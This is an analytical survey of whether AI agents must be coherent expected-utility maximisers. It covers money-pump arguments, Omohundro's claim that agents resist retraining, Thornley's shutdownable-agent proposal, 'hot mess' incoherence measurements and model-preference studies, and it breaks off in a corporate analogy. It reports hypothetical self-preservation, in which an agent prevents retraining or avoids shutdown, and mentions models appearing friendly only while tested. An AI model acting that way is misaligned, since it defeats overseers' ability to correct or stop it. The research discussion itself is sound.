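Directors 1 and 3 prefer A to B, directors 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and directors 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each director ranks the options consistently.

Suppose the capital is in bonds and a broker offers to move it to gas for $10,000. The board accepts by two votes to one. He then offers to move it from gas to oil, and later from oil to bonds, for the same fee each time. Both proposals also pass. The capital is back in bonds, the firm is $30,000 poorer, and the broker can make the same three offers again.

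A board that knew all three offers in advance would do better. The directors would see that if they moved to oil, they would end up back in bonds after the last vote. Most of them prefer gas to bonds, so they would pay one fee, move to gas and stop.

But foresight doesn't protect the board from a cleverer broker. He could offer to put the capital in oil today for a fee. If the board declines, it can choose gas for nothing tomorrow, and if it also declines gas, it can choose between oil and bonds for nothing the day after. The directors work backwards. On the last day they would choose bonds over oil, so tomorrow they would choose gas over waiting for bonds. Today's choice is therefore between oil with a fee and gas for nothing. If the fee is small, the majority pays it for oil, which the board could have had for nothing by waiting two days.

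This fits the definition of a money-pump argument in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality. Such an argument shows that someone who violates a requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face.

Omohundro expects an agent to keep its utility function because it judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. If a trading agent wants profit and an engineer proposes to retrain it to want low emissions, the agent can predict that it will earn less after retraining. It then has a reason to prevent the retraining, and an agent with almost any other goal about the future would have a similar reason.

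Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied agents that can change their own utility functions in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Whether such an agent would want to make a change depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate the future. If it uses its present function, a change usually looks bad. If it uses whatever function it will have by then, it might adopt one that gives every outcome the top score. Omohundro's argument therefore applies to agents of the first kind, and it assumes that the agent already has a goal worth protecting.

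### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that an AI system isn't worrying merely because it maximises expected utility, since any behaviour can be described that way. For example, if we assign a utility of 1 to whatever a randomly twitching robot in fact does in each situation, and 0 to every other action, the robot scores the maximum at every step. The board's circular trades also maximise utility if we assume that the board values trading in circles. But nobody thinks that a twitching robot will try to take over a power station, so being a maximiser in this sense can't be what makes an AI system dangerous.

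Shah also makes the point by imagining a world without chance, where an AI system could predict everything exactly. The axioms about probabilities would be irrelevant there, and the only remaining requirement would be that the system rank outcomes consistently. It would be strange to conclude from this alone that the system will seize power, yet the usual worries about AI don't seem to depend on the world being uncertain.

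One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but says it overlooks a connection between satisfying the axioms and having goals. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* offers such a connection. It restricts the utility function to the state of the world at some final time, so anything earlier matters only through its effect on that state.

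Suppose a delivery robot can move between any two of three depots every hour, its utility depends only on where it is at midnight, and it always stays where it is. If this behaviour is optimal, depot 1 must be at least as good as depot 2, because the robot could move from depot 1 to depot 2 and doesn't. The same reasoning applies in reverse and to every other pair of depots. The robot's behaviour is therefore optimal only if all three depots are equally good, in which case any other behaviour would also be optimal.

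The proof involves no broker and no fees, which the post presents as an answer to critics who say that no one will bother to exploit an AI system. The post concludes that coherence matters when an agent acts now to bring about results far off in time or space. A twitching robot may maximise something about its own next movement, but a system that makes and carries out long-term plans has to maximise in a much less trivial sense. The theorem covers only a world without uncertainty, and the post concedes that the proof fails if the agent doesn't know what state it is in.

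In the comments, a critic objects that one can still describe the far-off state in a way that makes any system count as optimising it. That seems right, although such descriptions would be so contrived that few people would mistake them for goals. The restriction also excludes some ordinary aims, which is a more practical problem. For example, a firm may want never to cheat a customer, but the state of the world at midnight may not show whether it has.

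In his comments on Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Shah says there are plausible arguments that an AI system will be goal-directed, but that they don't come from coherence theorems. One obvious candidate is an argument based on training. If developers reward an agent for results, a version that spends its budget moving money in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove that habit. This is a good reason to expect agents that care about results, at least in the kinds of situation that the developers used in training. But it is a prediction about what training produces, and people could train other kinds of system.

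### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the claim about exploitation itself. People who make the argument often cite theorems as proof that an agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it in some way and better in none. Thornley examined these theorems and found none that shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments, which are about bets that guarantee a loss, concern an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

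Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars each will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album might still be unable to choose if a dollar came with the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap violates completeness.

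A gap in an agent's preferences seems to make the agent exploitable. Suppose a collector owns the egg and swaps it for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg. She then swaps the album for a slightly scratched version of the egg, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either. She now has a scratched egg when she could have kept a perfect one.

However, her preferences did not force her to make both swaps. She could follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the perfect egg, she would then keep the album. Thornley shows that an agent that follows this rule is immune to every money pump used to argue that preferences must be complete. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the rule never makes it act against a preference.

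The trading firm's board could adopt the same rule, but would then have to override most of its directors. After the board has moved from bonds to gas and from gas to oil, the rule forbids a return to bonds, because bonds are worse than the gas it gave up, even though most directors prefer bonds to oil. The collector avoids this problem because the collector's preferences have a gap but no cycle. The case for avoiding cycles is therefore much stronger than the case for filling gaps.

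One defender, Shah, proved a small theorem in his exchange with Thornley: if an agent has a price for every swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that an agent can avoid cycles without having a utility function. The two agree that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility to avoid inferior strategies. Shah thinks it is harmless for an informal summary to leave out the condition that preferences are complete and transitive, but Thornley thinks that condition is a large part of what the argument was meant to establish.

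In *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, a defender of coherence arguments thinks Thornley is wrong on some details but concedes something close to his conclusion. None of the classic theorems shows, in a way that has real content, that a powerful agent is an expected utility maximiser. Proving this would first require a mathematical definition of a powerful agent. The defender's best candidate is a system that pushes the world into a small set of states. Such a system can be redescribed as maximising a utility function over those states.

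Another reply is that the collector's rule makes her preferences look complete from outside. Once she has traded the egg for the album, she behaves as if the album were at least as good, and an observer could fit a utility function to her later choices. But the function would depend on which offer came first. If she had started with the album and kept it, or had been offered a different swap, the observer would have fitted a different function. A utility function could describe her choices on any one afternoon, but no single function would describe them across all her afternoons.

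Thornley hopes to make practical use of such gaps by building them into AI agents. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* proposes training an agent to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. The trading agent would then prefer more profit to less if it runs until noon, and more to less if it runs until four, but would have no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at four. When it had to choose between lengths, it would choose at random. Given some further conditions, the agent would never pay to make one length more likely than another, so it would have no reason to interfere with its off switch. An ordinary profit maximiser would pay up to the expected value of the four extra hours to keep running until four.

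Thornley doesn't claim that future AI systems won't be maximisers. Ordinary training might make them so even if no theorem requires it.

### Goals without maximisation

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has written on both sides of this dispute. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argued against Shah that coherence arguments do give reason to expect advanced AI to become goal-directed, meaning that it would consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Such a force might act on the trading firm's board, because if the directors notice the $30,000 in fees, they will probably change how they vote. An early reply to Grace was that every agent still counts as maximising expected utility when this is understood as a pattern in behaviour. On this view, the argument needs a better account of goal-directedness before it needs a stronger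 case that AI will be coherent.

In a later essay, Grace questioned whether the goal-directedness we should expect is the dangerous kind. A true maximiser has a reason to control anything that could affect its goal, which may be almost everything. But maximising expected utility exactly takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so every real agent only approximates it. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents and imagines them along a spectrum. The spectrum has a thermostat near one end, then a thermostat that also opens the windows, and much further along, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by renovating the house, paying for research and eventually building a mining empire.

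Towards the weaker end, she imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. It could reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to make houses tidy. It would also be under no pressure to become more coherent, because none of its reflexes involve reflecting on itself. She thinks economic incentives favour such systems in some respects and maximisers in others. She also points to corporations as powerful goal-directed systems that nobody assumes are coherent.

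The reflex robot does badly when something unexpected happens, such as a child standing where it is about to swing its arm. Customers will pay for a robot that can cope, and coping requires some grasp of what the tidying is for. This pushes developers along Grace's spectrum, but not all the way, because a robot can find a way round a child without developing an interest in mining.

### Single, fixed and maximised

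The idealised agent has a single goal, the goal is fixed, and the agent maximises it. Each of these three claims can be false when the others are true, though the debate often treats them as one. A thermostat has a single fixed goal but doesn't maximise anything much. A chess program that its owner switches from winning to losing may pursue each goal as well as it can, but its goal isn't fixed. An agent might permanently value both profit and honesty, and never accept less of one without gaining more of the other, yet have no rate at which it would trade them. Its goals would be fixed and it would pursue them without waste, but no single utility function would represent them.

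A person who wants many things could still have a single utility function. It can include friendship, music and money, as long as the person trades them off at consistent rates. But most of us seem to have gaps in our preferences, and would struggle to say how much money would make up for a lost friend.

Even in a company, where profit puts everything on one scale, there is a single ranking of options only if the company's procedures produce one, for example because one person decides or because the directors happen to agree on enough. The directors in the example all wanted profit, but they disagreed about how to get it, and their votes formed a cycle.

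A language-model agent receives its main task from its prompt, usually along with standing instructions from the company that runs it. The trading agent's prompt may include instructions to make money, obey the law and keep clients informed, but no rule for how much profit to give up for a clearer email. The model will resolve such conflicts, but it may resolve the same conflict differently if the wording changes.

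Whether goals stay fixed is easier to judge. People's goals change when they have children, lose their faith or give up smoking, and few people try to prevent every such change. A company's owners can vote to change its purpose. The language-model agent's parameters stay the same, but its task changes with every prompt. If someone tells it to stop trading and write a report, it will ordinarily write the report. By Omohundro's argument, an agent with the fixed goal of profit would try to keep trading.

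One could answer that the agent does have a fixed goal, which is to do whatever its prompt says. This claim can be tested. An agent that maximised its success at following instructions would benefit from easy ones, so it might try to influence the people who write them. An agent that simply carries out each task would have no reason to do this. Both would write the report at noon, so an observer would have to look at what they do when they can affect later prompts.

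Nobody maximises expected utility in the strict sense, since neither a person nor a company can consider every available action. For language models, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study which found widespread violations of the four axioms, though fewer when models reasoned for longer. A simple model of an imperfect maximiser, suggested in *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

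$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta\,EU(a)}$$

With two actions worth 1 and 0, an agent with $\beta = 1$ takes the better one about 73% of the time, and one with $\beta = 5$ takes it more than 99% of the time. An agent with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random. The post compares such agents to language models that developers have trained to earn high ratings without straying too far from the text they first learned to predict. These models tend to produce what people rate highly but keep some of the patterns they learned earlier.

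| | Is the goal single? | Is it fixed? | Is it maximised? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | Only if she can weigh all her aims against one another | No | No |
| A company | Only if its procedures yield one consistent ranking | Until its owners or directors change it | No |
| A language-model agent | Often one main task, with other instructions of unclear weight | Within a task, usually; across prompts, no | Imperfectly, and partly at random |

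Not all of the risk arguments require an agent to have one fixed goal. An agent that pursued an aim for a single afternoon could do a lot of damage if it pursued that aim well enough. But the argument that an agent will resist correction depends heavily on its goal being fixed, or at least on the agent caring whether its goal stays fixed.

### Agents made of agents

The board is not a single optimiser because its three members want different things. Some researchers think this is normal, and that an individual mind is also made of parts with their own goals. On that view, a theory of agents should begin with the parts and explain how they come to act as one.

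In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as states and their citizens. He counts something as a higher-level agent if Dennett's intentional stance is useful both for the whole and for its parts. Above all, he wants the theory to use the same type of object at every level. If it describes an employee by her beliefs and goals, it must describe her company that way too. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent.

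The board's voting cycle shows how hard this demand is to meet. Each of the three directors has a ranking, but majority voting combines their rankings into a cycle, which isn't a ranking. Describing the board as the same sort of thing as a director therefore requires either changing the voting rule or using a looser idea of what a director is.

Kulveit also wants the theory to cover conflict between a whole and its parts, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal or gains agency at their expense. He says some people similarly run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their own motives, while he tries to find arrangements that all of his motives can accept. An AI model might also contain one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. He hopes the right theory could eventually define what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts.

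He sees some promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as ways for a system to keep what it senses close to what it expects. The theory describes almost everything as a kind of belief, which suits his demand for one type of object. Its agents choose actions that lower a quantity called expected free energy. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, simulated such agents playing games against one another and found that the group as a whole doesn't necessarily minimise this quantity. A group made up entirely of agents may therefore not be an agent itself by the theory's standard.

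A reader of Kulveit's essay suggested a test for when a group has an intention of its own. A choice is intentional if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin, and both toss coins. Each player's choice can be intentional, because a player who thinks her opponent can predict her does best by being unpredictable. But the pair's joint choice can't be intentional, because whatever the pair wanted, it could have done at least as well by picking one result outright. Two coin tosses give each of the four possible results a probability of 1/4, and the average of four utilities is never higher than the largest of them.

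Richard Ngo, who also works on AI alignment, counts the same fact about coin tosses against expected utility theory. He wants what he calls a scale-free theory of intelligent agency, which would apply equally to a drive within a person, the person and her country. He considers expected utility maximisation and active inference the two best existing candidates, but thinks neither is adequate. As he understands it, active inference can't yet describe bargaining between goals inside one agent. He proposes treating an agent as a coalition of cooperating smaller agents.

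His case against expected utility involves Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get and want to merge into one agent. If the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives every cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cake, so a trivial incentive could lead it to give all the cake to one of them. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin because that is fair. But an expected utility maximiser can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its results, so an agent that values the toss for its fairness violates the independence axiom.

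Much of the difficulty comes from assuming that the tenth cake is worth as much as the first. If each person's utility is instead the square root of the number of cakes they get, maximising an equally weighted sum gives Alice and Bob five cakes each, and counting Alice's utility double gives her eight and Bob two. Ngo's critics add that any sensible merger should leave no way to make both parties better off, and that under standard assumptions these are the mergers that maximise a weighted sum.

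Ngo replies that this assumes the parties can build such a maximiser and trust it. In practice a merger often means putting somebody in charge, who then has little reason to keep giving weight to the other side's goals. Married couples and democracies therefore leave power divided and accept some inconsistency. This seems true of most human groups, but it is less clear for AI systems, which might one day be able to inspect each other's goals. Ngo doubts that this would work for a neural network whose goals nobody can read.

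Ngo prefers the word "coalitional" to Kulveit's "hierarchical" because a hierarchy can have three layers that each do something quite different, and no single theory would then cover them all. One recent project under his supervision uses a game to model a person's past, present and future selves as players whose interests only partly coincide, according to *Richard Ngo*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS.

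One commenter on Kulveit thinks that a single human mind is "modeled very poorly as a composite of multiple agents", and that the idea appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. The commenter expects early general AI systems to have separate components too, but doesn't expect those components to be much like agents.

Suppose a smoker throws away her cigarettes at night and buys another packet in the morning. We could describe her as a healthy self and a smoking self fighting for control, or as one agent whose preferences change overnight and who knows that they will. Both descriptions explain why she might give her bank card to a friend before bed, but the second doesn't require two selves. The idea of subagents would be more useful if it predicted something that the single-agent description doesn't, such as the two selves striking bargains and keeping them.

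The trading firm's directors clearly help explain what it does. Each exists independently of the firm, can be interviewed, and could resign and behave much the same at another firm. A team of AI agents is similar, because an engineer can run each agent alone and see what it does. Nobody can yet do this with the supposed parts of a single model. If researchers found a component that tracked harmlessness, they would still have to show that it pursues harmlessness when circumstances change, because merely detecting harmful requests would not make it an agent.

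## How coherent people, organisations and AI models are

Coherence is the degree to which an agent's behaviour fits the consistent pursuit of one set of goals. Theorems don't establish how coherent real agents are, but researchers have tried to measure it. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that a common story about AI risk assumes that a very intelligent system will also be very coherent. He doubted this because humans, apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, constantly undermine their own plans. His "hot mess theory" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and he tested it with a small survey.

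### Ranking animals, people, organisations and models

Sohl-Dickstein recruited fourteen scientists he knew with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them wrote lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, including one of the list writers, then ranked all sixty entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the participants knew the hypothesis, and each ranker started from a random order.

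The intelligence raters had to judge what an entity is capable of, not how well it uses that capability. The coherence raters answered one question phrased in three ways: how well the entity's behaviour can be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function, how well that behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

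Within each class (living creatures, organisations and models), the entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Raters also considered models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence, but comparisons between classes are less reliable. At least one rater placed every organisation above every individual person for intelligence, because organisations consist of people and the rater saw no other way to compare them.

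The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. The overall trend was larger than the error bars, but Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

The raters may have been judging complexity. A thermostat has an obvious purpose, while a person may care about acrobatics, tax law and her children without any of these undermining the others. She would do badly on the question about a single utility function but well on the one about self-undermining behaviour. Someone who repeatedly joins a gym and quits a month later has a simpler aim but undermines it. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a related worry, that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that we don't understand.

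Critics also argued that influence on the world matters more than coherence. Amoebae behave more consistently than people, but people kill huge numbers of them by pouring bleach down a sink. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, yet it passes laws that everyone in the country has to obey.

Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for something like this. He suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system that has 10 units of capability and applies 80% of them coherently has an effective capability of 8. One that has 100 units and applies only 30% coherently has an effective capability of 30, so it is less coherent but much more powerful. The survey can't show how often this happens, because its rankings don't measure how much capability or coherence each entity has.

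### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Sohl-Dickstein later worked with a team that measured AI models' behaviour directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least thirty times each and examined how their errors varied. A model that makes the same mistake every time has a bias. If it makes different mistakes, or is right only some of the time, its results have variance. The team split the error into these two parts and defined incoherence as variance's share of the total:

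$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Suppose a model writes a program thirty times, and the program passes a given test in 60% of the runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average score is 0.6. That is 0.4 short of a perfect score, so the squared bias is 0.16. The variance of the scores is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and the incoherence is the variance's share of that error, 0.24/0.40, or 60%. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a related formula based on the probability a model gives to each answer.

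The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, all of which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned about a question, or the more actions they took to repair a program. Harder questions take longer, so this might only reflect difficulty. To check, the team divided the runs on each science question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. The software repairs showed the same pattern when the team divided the runs by number of actions.

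When Hägele and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning allowed, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so giving a model more time doesn't necessarily make it erratic. They suggest that a larger allowance helps a model correct its mistakes. An unusually long run, by contrast, might be one in which the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

The results for model size are mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors on these questions, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 did not.

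Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

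Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. If the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.02, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.005 and the incoherence from 67% to 33%. This works for exam questions, but a trading agent can't average four orders once it has sent the first to the broker.

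The team concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In its example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The team warns that a model could still coherently pursue a bad goal that its developers trained it to pursue.

### What the measure leaves out

Because incoherence is a share of the error, it can rise while everything that matters improves. For example, a new version of a model might have these scores:

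| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 25% |
| New version | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 67% |

The new version has a quarter of the old version's error, and its results vary less from run to run. It counts as more incoherent only because its bias fell by a larger proportion than its variance.

The effect is more striking with a single pass-or-fail test. If a model passes with probability $p$, its error is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its incoherence is $p$. A model whose pass rate rises from 20% to 90% therefore goes from 20% to 90% incoherent.

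By the same arithmetic, incoherence on a single test falls as the model fails more often. The rise in incoherence on longer software repairs therefore wasn't inevitable, although one commenter thought it obvious that variance would make up more of the error on complex tasks because models make more mistakes on them. The rise means that more of the failures came on tests that the model passes in some runs and fails in others.

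*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay on AI safety, objects that a rock is perfectly coherent by this definition, since it does the same thing every time. A superhuman system with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as extremely incoherent, but that should not reassure anyone it threatens. The essay also argues that in most of the experiments on model size, larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones. A commenter adds that the best strategy is sometimes random, as when someone plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each so that an opponent can't predict the next move.

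A defender of the paper replies in the comments that the rock is irrelevant because the question is what happens to very capable systems. He adds that variance might be evidence about goals, since we would expect a system that pursued the wrong goal very effectively to fail in the same way each time. Erratic failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not like this.

This seems reasonable, but an AI with a hidden aim would have little reason to pursue it during a science exam. It would try to answer correctly, and its mistakes would be ordinary. The essay makes a similar point about AI systems that deliberately seem friendly while people test them.

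A commenter replying on the paper's behalf accepts part of the criticism, saying that the word "coherence" caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They also acknowledge that the method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

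### Preferences in larger models

Another group of studies asks models what they prefer, and some of the results point the other way. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which it would prefer. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. It gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, it compares the gap between their averages with their combined spread:

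$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The chance of choosing $x$ is then $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

This function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the board's votes. Coin tosses would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cyclic. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

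Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

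An agent can have consistent preferences at one moment and still change its mind later. They also found that larger models discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, as people tend to, which can lead to such a change. In a simple version, the value of a reward to the agent is its amount divided by one plus the number of months until it arrives. The agent then prefers $100 now to $150 in a month, because the later sum is worth only $75 to it. But it prefers $150 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve, because those are worth about $10.70 and $7.70. If it chooses to wait for the $150 and can reconsider after a year, it will take the $100, which is then available immediately. The experiment did not test whether models reverse their choices in this way.

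Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenge the main result. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that coherent values should also extend to new cases. They therefore took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, an outcome about free speech could run from a town that tolerates private grumbling about the mayor to one that protects every peaceful protest. They compared each version twenty times with each of thirty other outcomes. If a model prefers a less desirable version to another outcome, it should also prefer the more desirable versions to that outcome.

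A model's preference for the ladder outcome should never drop as the outcome improves. Across 100 of these ladders and sixteen model set-ups, this held in only 59.5% of comparisons on average. The best result, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, was 80.1%. The models did recognise which versions were better, since they chose the better one about 97% of the time when they compared two directly. So a model might prefer strong protection to weak protection, weak protection to a new hospital, and a new hospital to strong protection.

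The test is strict, because one different answer in twenty can produce a drop. A curve that never falls still fitted the choices well on average, so the models usually responded in the right direction. However, Ajayi and colleagues report that the models mostly chose decisively, which makes it less likely that all the failures were near-ties.

Coherence did not rise steadily with size either. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the share of comparisons without a drop was:

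| Version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three versions, and the smallest with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But the figure for GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned. With reasoning on, models did much better on outcomes about life and species (89%) than on those about personal freedom (39%). Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in the texts they learned from.

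### From stated preferences to behaviour

A model could state consistent preferences between outcomes without caring about any of them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the finding that models state consistent preferences. They then offered models outcomes the models had rated highly in return for good work, to see whether the quality of the work would change. They conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model or affect what it does elsewhere.

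In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested how AI models handle trade-offs that might matter to an AI, such as accepting deletion, closer oversight or fewer computer chips. Of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off type they examined, only five showed what they consider meaningful coherence. In 26, they detected no trade-off, which could mean, for instance, that the model gave the same answer however high the stakes became.

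In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models chose between tasks and then had to do the ones they picked. They avoided tedious tasks and preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. So although stated preferences fail to motivate models, models may still have stable dispositions towards kinds of work. Their opinions about the state of the world may be only weak or borrowed.

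### Where the studies disagree

Most of these results can all be true, because the researchers measured different things:

| What researchers measured | What happens as intelligence, size or capability increases |
| --- | --- |
| Human judgments of coherence | It falls within each class |
| Variance's share of a model's error | It falls on easy questions, and stays level or rises on hard ones |
| Cycles in choices between varied outcomes | They become rarer |
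| Consistency when an outcome improves by steps | It shows no clear pattern |
| Consistency in choosing tasks to do | It rises |

A trading agent with coherent preferences can still make incoherent errors. It might prefer more profit to less in every comparison but miscalculate the firm's exposure to oil in a different way each morning. The firm's board has incoherent preferences, because its votes form a cycle that a broker can exploit. But if its three directors never change their rankings, the board votes the same way every time, so its decisions have no variance.

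Mazeika and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues both asked models to choose between outcomes from the same list, so their findings do conflict. Part of the conflict may come from the size of the differences they tested. A model may rank very different outcomes without cycles but make mistakes when an outcome improves by only one step. The two groups also tested different models, and developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes size a poor guide to how a model acquired its values. But if larger models were acquiring a single utility function, they should not make mistakes about small improvements this often.

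None of these results comes close to showing that a model is a fixed single-goal optimiser. Even in the study most favourable to that idea, the largest models picked their own highest-rated option in somewhat over 60% of open-ended questions. The results also don't show that models are too erratic to be dangerous. A model needs only enough consistency to finish a harmful task, and developers have strong commercial reasons to train models that can finish long tasks.

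### Organisations

Only the 2023 survey covered organisations, so the evidence about them consists of eleven people's rankings of one list. The way people make such lists could have created the trend. People may think of an institution because it is unusually clever or because it pursues one cause with unusual determination. Institutions that are neither clever nor determined tend to be obscure, so nobody lists them. Among those listed, the less clever ones will therefore tend to be more determined, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally.

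The trend may still be real. A commenter on the 2026 paper suggests that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. A large company has more departments that can work against one another. But it also has more projects, and it can run a search engine and a mapping service without either undermining the other.

Sohl-Dickstein proposed measuring coherence less subjectively, by the share of an organisation's money, staff or time that goes to activities with no direct link to its mission. He acknowledged that this would involve difficult choices, such as how to count the time a charity spends raising funds. The same problem would arise with the salaries of the trading firm's compliance staff, who earn no profit but may keep the firm in business.

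The distinction between bias and variance could also apply to a company. Suppose thirty customers send the trading firm the same complaint, and its rules entitle each to a refund. If the firm refuses all thirty, it has a bias, perhaps because a manager has misread the rules. If it refuses only five, depending on which clerk opens the letter, most of the problem is variance. A second clerk who checks each reply would catch some of the careless refusals but repeat the manager's mistake if she had learned the rules from him.

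Sohl-Dickstein speculated that internal rules might let companies direct many people towards a more coherent goal than any of them could manage alone. With the second clerk, for example, the firm's replies can be more consistent than either clerk's. But rules can also make a group less coherent, as when the board's majority vote turned three consistent rankings into a cycle.

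## What the comparison with corporations shows about powerful AI

Corporations are powerful agents that hardly anyone considers coherent, and people have lived alongside them for centuries. Their record might therefore be evidence about how dangerous powerful AI would be. Katja Grace uses it this way in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She takes the usual argument that AI could end humanity, replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout, and asks whether anyone still believes the conclusion. In outline, the altered argument runs:

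1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour pays and because incoherent systems may come under pressure to become more coherent.
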